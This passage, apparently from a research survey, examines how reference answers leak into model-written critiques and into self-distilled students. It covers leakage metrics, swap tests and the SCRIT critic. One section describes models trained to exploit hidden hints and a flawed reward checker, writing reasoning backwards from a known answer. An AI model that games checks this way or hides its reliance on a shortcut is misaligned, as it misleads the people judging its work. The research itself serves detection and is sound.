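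The same work gives a reason to distrust tests that show the observer only the explanation. On one set of commonsense questions, a model chose the right answer 68.6% of the time when given only a human explanation, and 80.8% of the time when also given the question. People write explanations to accompany a question, so a reader may need the question to recognize a leak. For example, "The final price is 5 below the original" doesn't reveal the answer to an observer who doesn't know that the original price was 80.

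REV, the score that Chen and colleagues base on usable information, changes what the explanation has to beat. They turn the question and answer into a single statement, such as "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." This vacuous rationale, *b*, contains the answer but no reason for it. They then train one model, *g*′, to predict the answer *y* from *b*, and another, *g*, to predict it from *b* and the real explanation *r*:

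REV = log *g*[*r*, *b*](*y*) − log *g*′[*b*](*y*)

An explanation that only restates the answer adds nothing to *b* and should score about zero. On commonsense questions, REV scored such explanations low, while LAS and RQ scored them high.

The difficulty is that *b* already contains the answer. As Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, point out, if *g*′ can read the answer from *b*, almost no uncertainty remains for a good explanation to remove. Their own metric tries to take the leak out of the explanation instead:

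1. A small model learns to predict the answer from the explanation alone, and the researchers identify the words that drive its predictions. They choose a small model because it tends to pick up shortcuts instead of reasoning.
2. A second model rewrites those words to suit each possible answer in turn, while the correct label stays the same.
3. The evaluator trains on all the versions, with a penalty unless the same predictor works best on every one. Words that change between versions therefore stop being useful.

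The score is the log-probability this evaluator assigns to the correct answer when given the explanation, minus the log-probability assigned by a model given only the question.

Jiang and colleagues tested the metric on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions. One question asks whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse, and the original explanation states that he is a person, that horses are bigger than people and that people can ride horses. The researchers compared such explanations with versions that added "The answer is True", with restatements of the question and answer, and with the bare answer. A good metric should score the explanations about equally with or without the added answer, and well above the restatements and bare answers.

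| Metric | Original | Original plus answer | Restatement | Bare answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RORA | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.043 | 0.038 |
| REV | −0.038 | 0.145 | −0.005 | 0.147 |
| LAS | 0.024 | undefined | 0.131 | undefined |
| RQ | 0.138 | 0.406 | 0.376 | 0.406 |

The scales differ, so only comparisons within a row make sense. Only RORA produces the right order. REV and RQ score the bare answer highest or tied for highest. REV does better on commonsense questions whose answer options change from one question to the next, where it scored the original explanations at 0.284 and the bare answers at −0.010. On the same questions, LAS still scored the bare answers higher, at 0.506 compared with 0.365 for the original explanations.

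RORA's scores for individual explanations correlated moderately with human ratings (0.36, compared with 0.05 for REV). RORA also needs tuning, because too strong a penalty makes the evaluator unlearn useful content along with the leak, and all scores fall towards zero.

### Adapting the metrics to critiques

A critique normally states its verdict, so if the observer must predict the verdict, every critique leaks and LAS is undefined. One would first have to delete the verdict and any correction, then test whether the comments on the steps still predict the verdict.

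Even then, LAS counts lucky guesses as leakage, and these are common because a verdict has only two possible values. Suppose 20 of 100 stripped critiques reveal the verdict, and the observer guesses at random on the other 80. It gets about 40 of those right, so LAS places about 60 critiques in the leaking group when only 20 belong there. The probability the observer assigns to the right verdict is more useful than a count of right and wrong guesses, if its probabilities are well calibrated.

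Alternatively, the observer could predict the reference answer, which suits explicit leakage better. RORA's search for leaking words then works less well because it averages each word's influence over the whole dataset. It can find "True", which reveals half the answers in StrategyQA, but not "75", which is the answer to one problem. For the commonsense questions, Jiang and colleagues had to use a different small model that compares the text with a list of options. Most mathematics problems have no such list, though a researcher could make one from the reference answer and some plausible wrong answers.

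More fundamentally, these metrics measure how much a reader can learn about the answer from a text, but leakage depends on how much knowing the answer helped the writer produce the text. A weak reader can learn from the sound critique of the shop problem that the price is 75, so the critique scores high, although any competent writer could have produced it without the reference. The two quantities are equal in Shannon's theory, but they can differ greatly for readers and writers with limited computing power, because reading an answer off a derivation can be easy even when writing the derivation is hard.

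A more direct measure is the conditional *V*-information from the reference to the critique, described in the previous section. For a single critique, one can estimate it by having a model compute the probability of the same text twice:

log₂ *p*(*c* | *x*, *y*, *r*) − log₂ *p*(*c* | *x*, *y*)

Splitting this sum by word shows where the reference made a difference. In "The final price is 75, not 80", most of the gain should come from the 75. In the sound critique, the preceding arithmetic already makes 75 predictable, so any gain is more likely to come from the opening words, "Step 3 is wrong".

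The model that computes these probabilities should be about as capable as the critic in training, because a stronger model that can solve the problem gains nothing from the reference. The measure misses stock phrases such as "According to the reference solution" because a model trained on the critiques predicts them equally well without the reference. A simple string search can find these phrases.

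### Removing or replacing the reference

The most direct way to measure how much a critique depends on the reference answer is to change what the writer sees. In a removal test, the writer judges the same candidate with and without the reference, and the researcher compares the verdicts.

One blind critique and one informed critique are not enough to measure leakage. Suppose a writer rejects a candidate in half of its blind attempts. Two blind critiques will then disagree half the time by chance. If the writer always rejects the candidate when shown the reference, a blind critique and an informed one will also disagree half the time, even though the reference now determines the verdict. Several runs under each condition would show the rejection rate rising from 50% to 100%.

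Accuracy can also be misleading. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, a judge reached a balanced accuracy of 0.645 on 500 pairs with no supporting material, 0.852 with the relevant knowledge, and 0.919 with the reference answer instead. The reference has an advantage partly because a correct answer repeats it, so the judge can accept that answer by matching the two.

Removing the reference also doesn't guarantee that the writer examines the steps. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) studies judges that first answer the question themselves and use that answer as their reference. When a judge's own answer was wrong, this made its judgements worse, because it penalised answers that might have been right. A critique writer that isn't shown the reference can likewise compare the solution's final answer with its own instead of checking the steps.

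In a swap test, the researcher gives the writer a wrong reference and counts how often the verdict follows it. When the candidate's answer is also wrong, the verdict is informative only if the two wrong answers match. In the shop problem, the candidate's answer is 80 and the true answer is 75. If the false reference is 85, a writer that follows it blindly and one that checks the arithmetic will both reject the candidate, so the verdict doesn't distinguish them, although the correction might. If the false reference is 80, a writer that depends on it will approve the candidate, while one that checks the arithmetic will still object to step 3.

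In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) prepared two references for each factual question, the original and a false one, and a candidate answer to match each. They told thirteen judge models to grade against whichever reference they were given, so a judge was accurate if it accepted matching pairs and rejected the rest. The false reference was either a random answer of the same type, such as another person's name, or a plausible one that GPT-5 had written. The table shows accuracy on a set of science questions, first under the original reference and then under the false one.

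| Judge | Random false reference | Plausible false reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% → 36.2% | 92.0% → 78.8% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% → 49.8% | 99.1% → 77.1% |
| Qwen-3-30B with reasoning | 99.0% → 85.2% | 99.2% → 95.7% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% → 95.3% | 99.4% → 98.1% |

A fall in accuracy here means the judge did *not* follow the reference. Most often it rejected a candidate that matched the false reference, apparently because the reference contradicted the judge's own correct answer. When Lee and colleagues chose a false reference that matched the judge's own incorrect answer, the gap almost disappeared.

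For grading, they treat overruling a false reference as a failure. For critique writing it is partly good news, because it shows that the writer is not just copying the reference. But the two strongest judges in the table followed false references nearly every time. This may be because they were instructed to grade against the reference. A writer asked whether the solution is true might behave differently, so a swap test has to use the same prompt as the critique pipeline.

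Judges follow a false reference much more readily when they have no knowledge that contradicts it. In Ma and colleagues' study of tool calls, the correct value may be something like a vehicle ID, which no model can know in advance. Another model wrote a short reference text for each value, and the researchers changed only the value in that text. On two of three benchmarks, the four judges' acceptance of correct values fell by 15 to 57 percentage points, and their acceptance of wrong values rose by 20 to 58. Even among correct values that a judge had accepted without any reference text, acceptance fell by 11 to 54 points.

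On the third benchmark, a simple rule generated the wrong values, and the judges rejected nearly all of them before the swap. Acceptance rose by at most 20 points afterward. Plausibility seems to matter in addition to knowledge. Lee and colleagues likewise found that judges resisted random replacements more than plausible ones.

A swap test on easy problems will underestimate dependence. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) found that judges struggle on questions they could not answer themselves. It also found that a small judge, Qwen 2.5 7B, agreed better with human annotators when given good references than the much stronger GPT-4o did when given references written by a model.

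References can also be flawed without anyone planting errors in them. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) examined 26 answers that a dataset had marked as wrong because they did not match its references, although human annotators judged them correct. Judges that saw only the references gave these answers average scores of 0.29 to 0.34, while judges that saw retrieved facts gave them 0.65 to 0.78. Across 624 answers, judging by the references wrongly rejected 66 and wrongly accepted only 5. A critique writer with an incomplete reference would probably err in the same direction, by inventing faults in good solutions.

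These tests measure the writer's behaviour and can be too strict about an individual critique. A removal test counts a critique as dependent on the answer even if the writer used the answer only to find an error and then explained that error soundly. Scoring critiques by whether they lead to a correct revision can be too lenient, because a leaked answer also produces a correct revision.

### Confidence that comes too early

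Running a writer many times takes a lot of compute. In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) label their test data by removing hints, then look for a sign of the same fault that takes less compute to detect. They study models that solve mathematics and coding problems, not models that write critiques. They call reasoning a shortcut if the model answers correctly with a hint but incorrectly without it.

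In one setting, the prompt contains an explicit hint, "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is", followed by the correct answer. In a second setting, the hint is hidden. For mathematics, each question's number equals its answer, and the model learns to exploit this during training. In a third, the checker that rewards the model during training has a flaw, such as accepting any multiple of 5. For this setting, the researchers leave the prompt unchanged and mark the same answer again with a sound checker.

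To detect shortcuts, Zhang and colleagues cut the reasoning off after each step and make the model answer. They measure its confidence by how concentrated its probabilities are on a few possible first tokens of the answer. In genuine reasoning, confidence tends to rise gradually over the steps. In shortcut reasoning, it is often high from the start, because the model has already settled on an answer and the remaining text only rationalises it. They call this premature answer commitment and measure it by the area under the curve of confidence over the steps.

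They compared this method with two others. One asks GPT-4o to read the reasoning and look for signs of cheating. The other, TRACE, samples eight answers at each cut-off point. The table gives F1 scores for the model Qwen2.5-3B. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one number, with a maximum of 1.

| Method | Mathematics, explicit hint | Mathematics, hidden hint | Code, explicit hint | Code, hidden hint |
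|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o reading the text | 0.641 | 0.622 | 0.627 | 0.384 |
| TRACE | 0.658 | 0.902 | 0.626 | 0.658 |
| Early confidence | 0.732 | 0.904 | 0.633 | 0.748 |

Early confidence matches or beats TRACE in this table and is about 15 times faster. However, it detects shortcuts less reliably when the hint is explicit than when it is hidden, and the explicit hint is the closest parallel to a writer with a reference in its prompt. With the explicit hint, the probability that early confidence ranks a random shortcut above a random piece of genuine reasoning was 0.784 in mathematics and only 0.637 in code, where 0.5 is chance.

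The labels are also noisy if they come from a single pair of runs. A model that solves a problem half the time, with or without the hint, will succeed with the hint and fail without it in a quarter of such pairs.

GPT-4o's weak results show that a good rationalisation is hard to detect from its text. Reward models, which score responses during training, also did poorly. Among the mathematics responses that two leading reward models accepted, the average accuracy was 9.4 percentage points higher than the share that had reached their answer without relying on a hint. Zhang and colleagues suggest that reasoning written backwards from a known answer often looks more fluent and convincing than genuine reasoning.

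One could apply the method to critiques by cutting a critique off after each comment and forcing a verdict. This would reveal little about a writer with the reference, because it can give the verdict before its first comment even when its critique is sound. A blind writer will be equally confident that early if the problem is as easy as the shop example. The method also requires the model's token probabilities, which developers do not always have when the writer is a commercial model.

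Checking how certain a critic is of its verdict before it comments on any step is more informative for the trained critic, which has no reference answer. If that critic is already certain of its verdict on a hard problem, the verdict is probably not based on the comments it writes afterward.

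## What happened to models trained by a teacher that saw the answer?

During 2026, many researchers tested a method in which a model that sees the reference answer teaches a copy of itself that does not. *One Symptom, Three Levers*, an August review, counts more than two hundred papers on it. Most of these experiments train solvers, which answer problems, rather than critics. They are still relevant because the student, like a critic, must later work without material that shaped its training.

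### How self-distillation works

The review describes the standard version, on-policy self-distillation, which repeats these steps:

1. The student receives only the problem and writes a solution of up to 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words).
2. The teacher, a frozen copy of the same model, receives the problem, the reference and an instruction to reason for itself. It writes nothing. At every position in the student's solution, it gives a probability to each of about 150,000 possible next tokens.
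3. A program compares these probabilities with the student's own at the same positions.
4. Training adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

Let the student's solution have *N* tokens. At position *n*, the student gives token *v* the probability *sₙ*(*v*), based on the problem and the text so far. The teacher, which also has the reference, gives it *tₙ*(*v*). The loss is

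loss = (1/*N*) Σ*ₙ* Σ*ᵥ* min{ *tₙ*(*v*) log [*tₙ*(*v*) / *sₙ*(*v*)], τ }

Without the cap τ, the inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities. The cap stops any single token from dominating.

Suppose the student has finished a step and gives "Wait" a probability of 0.20 and "So" a probability of 0.80. The teacher can see from the reference where the solution is heading, and gives them 0.02 and 0.98. Ignoring the cap, the loss at this position is

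0.98 × log₂(0.98/0.80) + 0.02 × log₂(0.02/0.20) ≈ 0.22 bits

Training then makes "Wait" less likely and "So" more likely. The student learns to pause less often here without learning the reference answer that made pausing unnecessary for the teacher.

Unlike in fine-tuning on finished critiques, the student writes all the text, and the reference influences training only through the teacher's probabilities. The student can still pick up phrases that cite the reference, as in the output that Yang and colleagues printed.

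### Gains from standard self-distillation

According to the review, the researchers who introduced the method reported raising the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, from 36.7% to 43.9% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. The higher figure was the best result during training, and accuracy at the end was 41.1%. AIME has only 30 questions, so each is worth more than 3 percentage points.

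Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, found that training with a teacher that saw full solutions improved accuracy at three model sizes. Average accuracy over the AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025 competitions, using the best checkpoint for each, rose by 8.0 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter model, 3.2 points at 4 billion and 4.5 points at 8 billion.

Self-distillation also needs less generated text than GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that rewards whole attempts by their final answers. In the original comparison, GRPO sampled eight attempts of up to 16,000 tokens per problem, while self-distillation needed one short attempt. However, the review cites a measurement on an 8-billion-parameter model in which each training step took 20.6 seconds with self-distillation and 11.2 seconds with GRPO.

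Privileged information has also helped AI agents. Penaloza and colleagues recorded the actions a stronger model took to complete customer-service and travel-planning tasks. They gave their teacher either the full tool calls, only the names of the tools, or a hint that the model in training had written from the record. They trained the teacher and student together, and this beat the usual method of imitating the stronger model's actions and reasoning and then applying reinforcement learning, even though their teacher never saw that reasoning. The gains extended from the retail tasks used in training to airline tasks.

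The agents' training also rewarded success at the task, whereas the loss above only measures how closely the student matches the teacher.

### Models that reason at length can get worse

Many recent models have a thinking mode, in which they write a long chain of reasoning, check it and revisit mistakes before they answer. In the early self-distillation experiments, this mode was mostly off while the student wrote its training solutions.

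Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, left it on. They trained five models with a teacher that saw full solutions, then tested them on the same three competitions with up to 38,912 tokens per attempt. All five models got worse, by between 0.8 and 6.4 percentage points. The largest loss was from 37.2% to 30.8%, a relative fall of 17%.

To find out whether the solution was responsible, they trained the worst-affected model with a larger teacher, once with the solution and once without.

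| Training of Qwen3-1.7B | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 37.2% |
| Copy of itself as teacher, with solution | 30.8% |
| 8-billion-parameter teacher, without solution | 39.2% |
| 8-billion-parameter teacher, with solution | 35.0% |

The larger teacher helped only when it was not shown the solution. All the training runs stopped at 4,096 tokens, so the short training length cannot be the only reason the teacher failed to help when it was shown the solution.

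The harm also depended on how long the models could reason. With 4,000 to 8,000 tokens per attempt, the trained models did as well as before or better. With more than 32,000, their advantage shrank or became a loss, and their answers were much shorter than the untrained models'. The trained models, which did not see the solution, had learned to be brief from a teacher that did. With the solution in its prompt, the teacher could write short answers and still keep or improve its chance of solving a problem at least once in several attempts.

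Kaur and colleagues then looked at individual words. In one attempt that ended in a wrong answer, the student had written "But wait". The teacher, which had seen the solution, gave "wait" less than a hundredth of the probability that the student gave it, and favoured words that dismissed the doubt. The teacher also discouraged words of doubt in an attempt that reached the right answer.

After training, the five models used 17% fewer verification words, such as "check", per thousand tokens. They also used 2.5% fewer words that signal a change of course and 4.5% fewer hedges, such as "maybe". In the experiment with the larger teacher, the rate of "wait" also fell, from 3.85 to 2.54 per thousand tokens when that teacher saw the solution, but only to 3.79 when it did not.

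Kaur and colleagues do not claim to have shown that the models failed because they stopped checking their work, and a later experiment gives a reason to doubt it. In *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) trained the same models on either short, direct answers or long attempts in thinking mode. With the same references, training on the short answers improved the models, while training on the long attempts made them worse. Yet the teacher lowered the probability of words such as "wait" and "check" in both cases. Relaxing the loss at those words barely changed how often the student used them.

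Suppressed checking may still contribute, but it can't by itself explain why one kind of training helped and the other did harm. The two kinds differed not only in their use of thinking mode but also in how much of an attempt the loss covered. It covered only the first 1,024 tokens, which included all of a short answer but only the beginning of a long one.

Training with a teacher that saw the answer does not always harm the model. When Kaur and colleagues trained on a number puzzle instead of general mathematics, one thinking model lost 1.1 points and another gained 1.6.

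### Changing what the teacher sees

If a full solution can do harm, something less revealing might work better. The review collects results for seven kinds of privileged information:

| What the teacher sees | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Final answer only | 59.5 on a general exam, against 63.0 with no extra material, when a strong model taught a weak one; little change in self-distillation |
| Full worked solution | Relative loss of up to 17% in models that reason at length |
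| First half of the reasoning, with limited influence from the rest | Over 20% fewer cases of the student relying on shortcuts |
| Plan or step-by-step hints | 71.3 on the same exam, against 63.0, when a strong model taught a weak one |
| Critique aligned with the student's steps | 5.27 points above a full solution |
| Rubric (list of criteria) | More varied answers, small gains in accuracy |
| Results of running the student's code | 48.8% on coding problems, against 41.2% for GRPO |

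These results come from different models, tests and baselines, so they can't be used to rank the kinds of privileged information. The review still treats the final answer as the riskiest kind, based on the rule that privileged information helps only if the student could reconstruct it on its own.

A teacher shown only the final answer can still follow the student's approach to the problem, but the evidence is mixed on whether this does less harm than showing it the full solution. In self-distillation, Kaur and colleagues found that showing only the answer did less harm. Tian and colleagues found the two almost equal for their larger models, with differences of at most 0.2 points.

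Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, trained Qwen3-1.7B on 282 mathematics problems with a teacher that saw either the reference solution or a critique of the student's attempt written by the much larger QwQ-32B. Over 12 attempts at each of 30 test problems, average accuracy was 35.83% with the critique, 30.56% with the solution and 19.72% with GRPO.

The critique's 5.27-point advantage over the solution amounts to 19 of 360 attempts. Kara and Ersoy also chose the best checkpoint for each method and metric using the same 30 problems on which they report results. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a small experiment with one small model.

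The proposed explanation is that the critique matches the student's attempt more closely than a reference solution does. When a reference solution uses different notation or a different method, the teacher gives lower probabilities to the student's words almost everywhere, even when every step is correct. The critique repeats the correct steps, replaces the first wrong one and continues in the student's style, so the teacher lowers those probabilities mainly around the error.

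The critique's wording matters a great deal. If it calls a step correct without repeating it, the teacher again marks down correct text. If it quotes the wrong step before correcting it, the teacher tends to favour the error, because language models readily copy text in their context. Some of the benefit may therefore come from copying rather than the quality of the judgement.

The teacher, QwQ-32B, saw the reference solution when it wrote the critique. It was instructed to decide whether a finished attempt was wrong by comparing its final answer with the reference answer, then find the earliest error. For a wrong attempt, it had to write out the rest of the correct solution, including the answer. The experiment therefore compares two ways of presenting the answer, rather than a teacher that has the answer with one that lacks it. The critique also added the work of a larger model, which could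 solve all the selected problems itself.

**A rubric instead of an answer.** *PaperGym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trained models to write research plans, which have no single right answer. It based its questions on the goals and background of published papers, and its reference answers on the papers' methods and experiments. Another model wrote a rubric of ten yes-or-no criteria for each question, drawing partly on the reference answer. The table shows scores out of 100 for Qwen3-1.7B.

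| What the teacher saw | Originality of method | Design of experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 10.76 | 8.58 |
| Rubric | 14.16 | 10.45 |
| Reference answer | 13.08 | 9.57 |
| Both | 13.81 | 9.17 |

All three teachers improved the models, even though the models were in thinking mode. Adding the reference answer to the rubric made the result worse, perhaps because the reference is a single plan and led the teacher away from others that would also meet the criteria. The comparison somewhat favours the rubric, since the test also scored plans against rubrics.

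These rubrics do not fit the review's rule easily, because they helped even though the student could not simply have reconstructed most of their criteria. A judge model rated only 3.7% of the criteria as directly inferable from the question. In a separate 400-step run, however, self-distillation alone peaked on a test of research questions at around step 200 and then declined.

Tian and colleagues also tested hints in place of solutions. They had a large model condense each solution into the name of a strategy, a general way of framing the problem, or just its mathematical category, and told it never to give the final answer. The table shows average accuracy on the three competitions, again using the best checkpoint for each.

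| What the teacher saw | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 35.93% | 60.28% | 62.13% |
| Full solution | 43.89% | 63.43% | 66.67% |
| Strategy | 40.83% | 64.07% | 68.24% |
| Framing | 42.78% | 64.81% | 66.85% |
| Category | 43.61% | 64.63% | 67.22% |
| Final answer | 42.13% | 63.61% | 66.76% |

The smallest model did best when its teacher saw the full solution, and the two larger models did best when the teacher saw a hint. Showing the teacher the problem's category, which took about 18 tokens, came within 0.3 points of the full solution for the smallest model and beat it for the larger two. A label such as "number theory" seems unlikely to teach a model to solve a problem, so it is unclear how much of any of these gains comes from the reference.

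A check of the hints for 1,200 problems found none that copied the answer, but 1.42% of the strategies gave it away in another form. When the much smaller Qwen3-8B wrote the hints, that share rose to 4.17%. The broad categories leaked the answer in less than 0.2% of cases with either model.

### The reference or the prompt?

Putting a reference answer in the teacher's prompt gives the teacher information about the problem. It also changes how the teacher writes, as any long block of worked mathematics might. Giving the teacher a reference answer to a different problem can separate these effects.

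Shrestha and Tessier trained a Qwen3-8B student with a teacher that was shown solutions, keeping thinking mode off for both. The student's average accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems was 35.6% before training, 59.5% after training with a teacher that saw the correct solutions, and 67.6% when the teacher saw solutions to other problems instead.

Without any reference, this teacher would have been identical to the untrained student, so the loss would have started at zero and the student would have learned nothing. The prompt mattered, but the correct solution was not what made it useful. When the teacher used thinking mode, the reference was unnecessary, and the student reached 60.3% without it and 59.4% with it.

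The student's predictions moved more towards the model's own thinking mode than in the direction the reference would have pushed them. This fits the idea that training brings out existing abilities, but Shrestha and Tessier don't regard it as proof, because much of the same pattern appeared when they measured against material from other problems.

Zhang and colleagues ran a more detailed comparison with 5,319 problems. Each problem had six versions of the reference, from the bare answer to a full record of the reasoning, all ending in the same correct answer. The teacher used thinking mode. The student wrote short, direct answers in training but used thinking mode in the test. The table gives the gain of the trained Qwen3-1.7B over the untrained model.

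| What the teacher saw | Average length in tokens | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| No reference | 0 | 1.80 |
| Answer to a different problem | 13 | 1.67 |
| Correct answer | 13 | 2.41 |
| Central method | 76 | 2.15 |
| Key steps | 284 | 2.80 |
| Polished solution | 526 | 3.10 |
| Summary | 841 | 2.54 |
| Full reasoning | 4,916 | 2.38 |

More than half of the largest gain occurred without a reference. The polished solution added 1.30 points (95% interval 0.20 to 2.41), but this difference was no longer statistically significant after Zhang and colleagues corrected for six comparisons.

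Results from a second model, SmolLM3-3B, are better evidence that the reference's content can matter. After 50 training steps, the student whose teacher saw the full reasoning scored 2.0 points higher than the one trained without a reference. By step 100, every version had fallen below the untrained model, though the one with the full reasoning had lost less. But when the step-50 models were tested with thinking mode off, the student trained with the full reasoning scored 10.63 points lower than the one trained without a reference. A reference can therefore appear useful or harmful depending on when and how the student is tested.

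The teacher's advice can also depend on which correct reference it sees. Saadi and Wang (2026), in *One Teacher, Many Views*, kept the problem and the student's text fixed and gave the teacher one of two correct solutions. The teacher's next-token probabilities could differ sharply between the two.

In the shop problem, suppose the student has written "The price becomes 80 ×". The next number is 0.75 in a solution that applies the cut first and 1.25 in one that applies the rise first. Either order gives 75. A student trained with only one of these solutions learns to prefer that solution's order for no mathematical reason.

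Saadi and Wang reduce this dependence by averaging the teacher's probabilities over four partial views of the reference, each with different parts hidden. On 500 problems, this made the teacher less sensitive to the choice of solution in 80.4% of cases. The averaged probabilities were about as definite as before, so the improvement did not come from making the teacher vaguer. They also report better accuracy than with standard self-distillation. The average is a version of the blend that an ideal critic learns, but it is computed from several views of one reference before training rather than learned by the student.

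### What carries over to critics

None of these studies trained a critic, so any conclusion about critics is an inference from the results on solvers. Those results show that giving a teacher the correct reference can make it a worse teacher, and that a student can learn to write as if it knows the answer when it doesn't. Critics may be especially prone to these problems because their whole task is checking, and a teacher that has the reference has little need to check.

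Self-distillation could even teach a critic hidden dependence directly. Suppose a critic judging the shop solution has written "Steps 1 to 3 are correct. The solution is". Its most likely next word is "correct", but a teacher shown the answer, 75, would favour "incorrect". Training would then push the critic towards rejecting a solution after approving every step. The teacher would also have favoured different words earlier, where the critic approved step 3, and that is the correction the critic needs. But the loss averages over both positions and doesn't prioritise the earlier one.

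Kara and Ersoy's result does not show that critiques written with the reference answer are safe training data for a critic. Their solver learned from a teacher that had read such critiques, but it never learned to write them. A sentence that gave away the answer could still help the teacher locate an error. A critic fine-tuned on the same text would have to produce that sentence itself, along with a verdict that the critique's writer reached by comparing final answers.

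Their instructions to the writer are more transferable. They include the rule that "The reference is an answer key, not a required path" and a request for corrections in the candidate's own notation. A critique written this way is less likely to reject a valid method just because the reference uses another.

Critics need the same control experiments. If a critic improves after training on critiques written with a reference, the improvement might come from practice with the format or from abilities it already had. A fair comparison would train a second critic on critiques of the same solutions, written by a model that did not see the reference. References from other problems worked surprisingly well for solvers but would be a poor control for critics, because a critique writer that relied on them would reject correct solutions.

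Saadi and Wang's comparison suggests a further test for individual critiques. A developer could have the model critique the same candidate several times with each of two correct solutions that use different methods. An objection that appears repeatedly with one solution and never with the other probably reflects that solution's method rather than an error in the candidate. The test would not detect a model that reaches its verdict by comparing answers, because both solutions have the same final answer.

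## How much of the answer does the writer need to see?

Developers can reduce leakage by showing the writer less of the reference, but the writer then misjudges more solutions. Published methods range from showing it a full worked solution to showing it none of the reference. The table illustrates them with the shop problem, where the candidate answers 80 instead of 75.

| What the writer sees | In the shop problem |
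|---|---|
| Full solution | "25% off 80 leaves 60. Adding 25% of 60, which is 15, gives 75." |
| Masked solution | "25% off 80 leaves A. Adding 25% of A, which is B, gives C." |
| Verdict | "The candidate's answer is wrong." |
| One criterion, and only after a blind attempt fails | "The second 25% applies to the reduced price." |
| Nothing | |

Showing the writer less of the answer reduces explicit leakage more reliably than it reduces hidden dependence. If the reference answer is 75, a writer that hasn't seen it can't copy it. But a writer told only that the solution is wrong can still approve every step and then reject the result. The trade-off between accuracy and leakage is hard to quantify because researchers who use these methods have measured accuracy in detail but mostly describe leakage through examples.

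### A full solution

Tang and colleagues developed SCRIT (Self-evolving CRITic) to test whether a model can improve at writing critiques without learning from human critics or a stronger model. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct is both the writer and, after training, the critic.

Seven other models each attempted the same mathematics problems once, and the researchers kept the problems that had at least one right and one wrong solution. For each candidate solution, correct or wrong, they picked another model's correct solution at random as the reference. Unlike in AutoMathCritique, the presence of a reference therefore doesn't reveal whether the candidate is correct, but comparing the last lines of the two solutions still does.

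The writer works in four stages:

1. **Reference analysis.** It describes the main concepts, the crucial steps and the likely pitfalls in the reference solution.
2. **Critique of each step.** It checks the candidate's steps in order, with the help of that analysis, and stops at the first error.
3. **Conclusion.** It gives its verdict.
4. **Correction.** It completes the solution correctly from the first error onward.

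Tang and colleagues train the critic without the reference solution in its input or the analysis of that solution in the text it learns to write.

Leaving out the analysis may remove reasoning that the critique relies on. If the analysis of the shop problem explains that the second percentage applies to a smaller amount, the comment on step 3 can be as short as "this ignores the change of base". The critic has to learn to write that comment without the explanation that led to it.

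Before training, the critiques must also pass a check that the researchers call self-validation. The same model, now without the reference, reads each correction as if it were a new solution and must find no errors in it. The check is meant to catch critiques that approve every step and then reject the answer. In the shop problem, the correction attached to such a critique would keep the claim that the two changes cancel and then give the price as 75. A reader can see that contradiction without the reference.

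Self-validation doesn't check the comments, so a false objection can pass if the correction after it is sound. The checker is also the same model that was given a reference because it tended to approve flawed solutions.

About 342,000 of 665,000 candidates yielded a usable critique. The researchers trained on 170,000 of these, half of them for correct solutions. They then compared the result with that of training on critiques written in other ways for the same problems and solutions.

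| Critiques used in training | Accuracy after correction | F1 for finding errors |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 53.0% | 37.8 |
| Written with a reference | 58.3% | 45.1 |
| Written without a reference | about 55.1% | about 38.7 |
| Written about planted errors | 49.0% | unstable |

Accuracy after correction is the share of cases in which the critic's correction reaches the right answer. The F1 score combines performance on right and wrong solutions. The critic gets credit for a wrong solution only if it locates the first error to within one step and corrects the solution.

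Training on reference-guided critiques, whatever leakage they contained, raised the critic's F1 by 7.3 points over the untrained model, while training on blind critiques raised it by only 0.9. No model in this comparison saw a reference during the test, so none could have scored well by copying the answer.

To produce critiques of planted errors, the writer first inserted a mistake into a correct solution. Most of these mistakes were simple arithmetic slips or mixed-up variables, and training on the critiques made the model less accurate. Knowing exactly where an error is doesn't help if it is unlike the errors models really make.

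SCRIT's gains were uneven. Accuracy after correction rose from 39.7% to 50.0% on deliberately wrong solutions, but only from 61.7% to 62.9% on the model's own solutions. F1 rose by 11.3 points on grade-school problems and by 0.9 on PRM800K, another benchmark in which people had marked the faulty steps.

### What self-validation contributes

To measure the effect of self-validation, Tang and colleagues trained the model on 10,000 critiques with and without the check. Without it, accuracy fell from 56.8% to 56.0% and F1 fell from 40.2 to 37.2, slightly below the untrained model's F1. In this experiment, giving the writer a full solution made the critic better at finding errors only when the researchers also filtered the critiques. With the filter, training on 10,000 reference-guided critiques improved F1 more than training on 170,000 blind ones.

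The check also removes ordinary mistakes, so the three-point loss doesn't directly measure leakage. In one rejected example, the writer missed the first error in a trigonometry solution, at step 12, even though it had a correct solution to compare with. Its correction then reached a wrong answer.

Self-validation also favours easy problems. Critiques passed for 91.8% of candidates from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, but only 27.1% of those from olympiads. A model that can't solve an olympiad problem may fail to write a valid correction or recognise one.

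In another test with 10,000 critiques, the researchers measured a problem's difficulty by the number of different answers the seven models gave. Selecting the problems with the fewest different answers raised F1 from 40.2 to 42.3, and selecting those with the most lowered it to 38.1. The writer needs the reference most on hard problems, but its critiques of those problems seem least useful for training.

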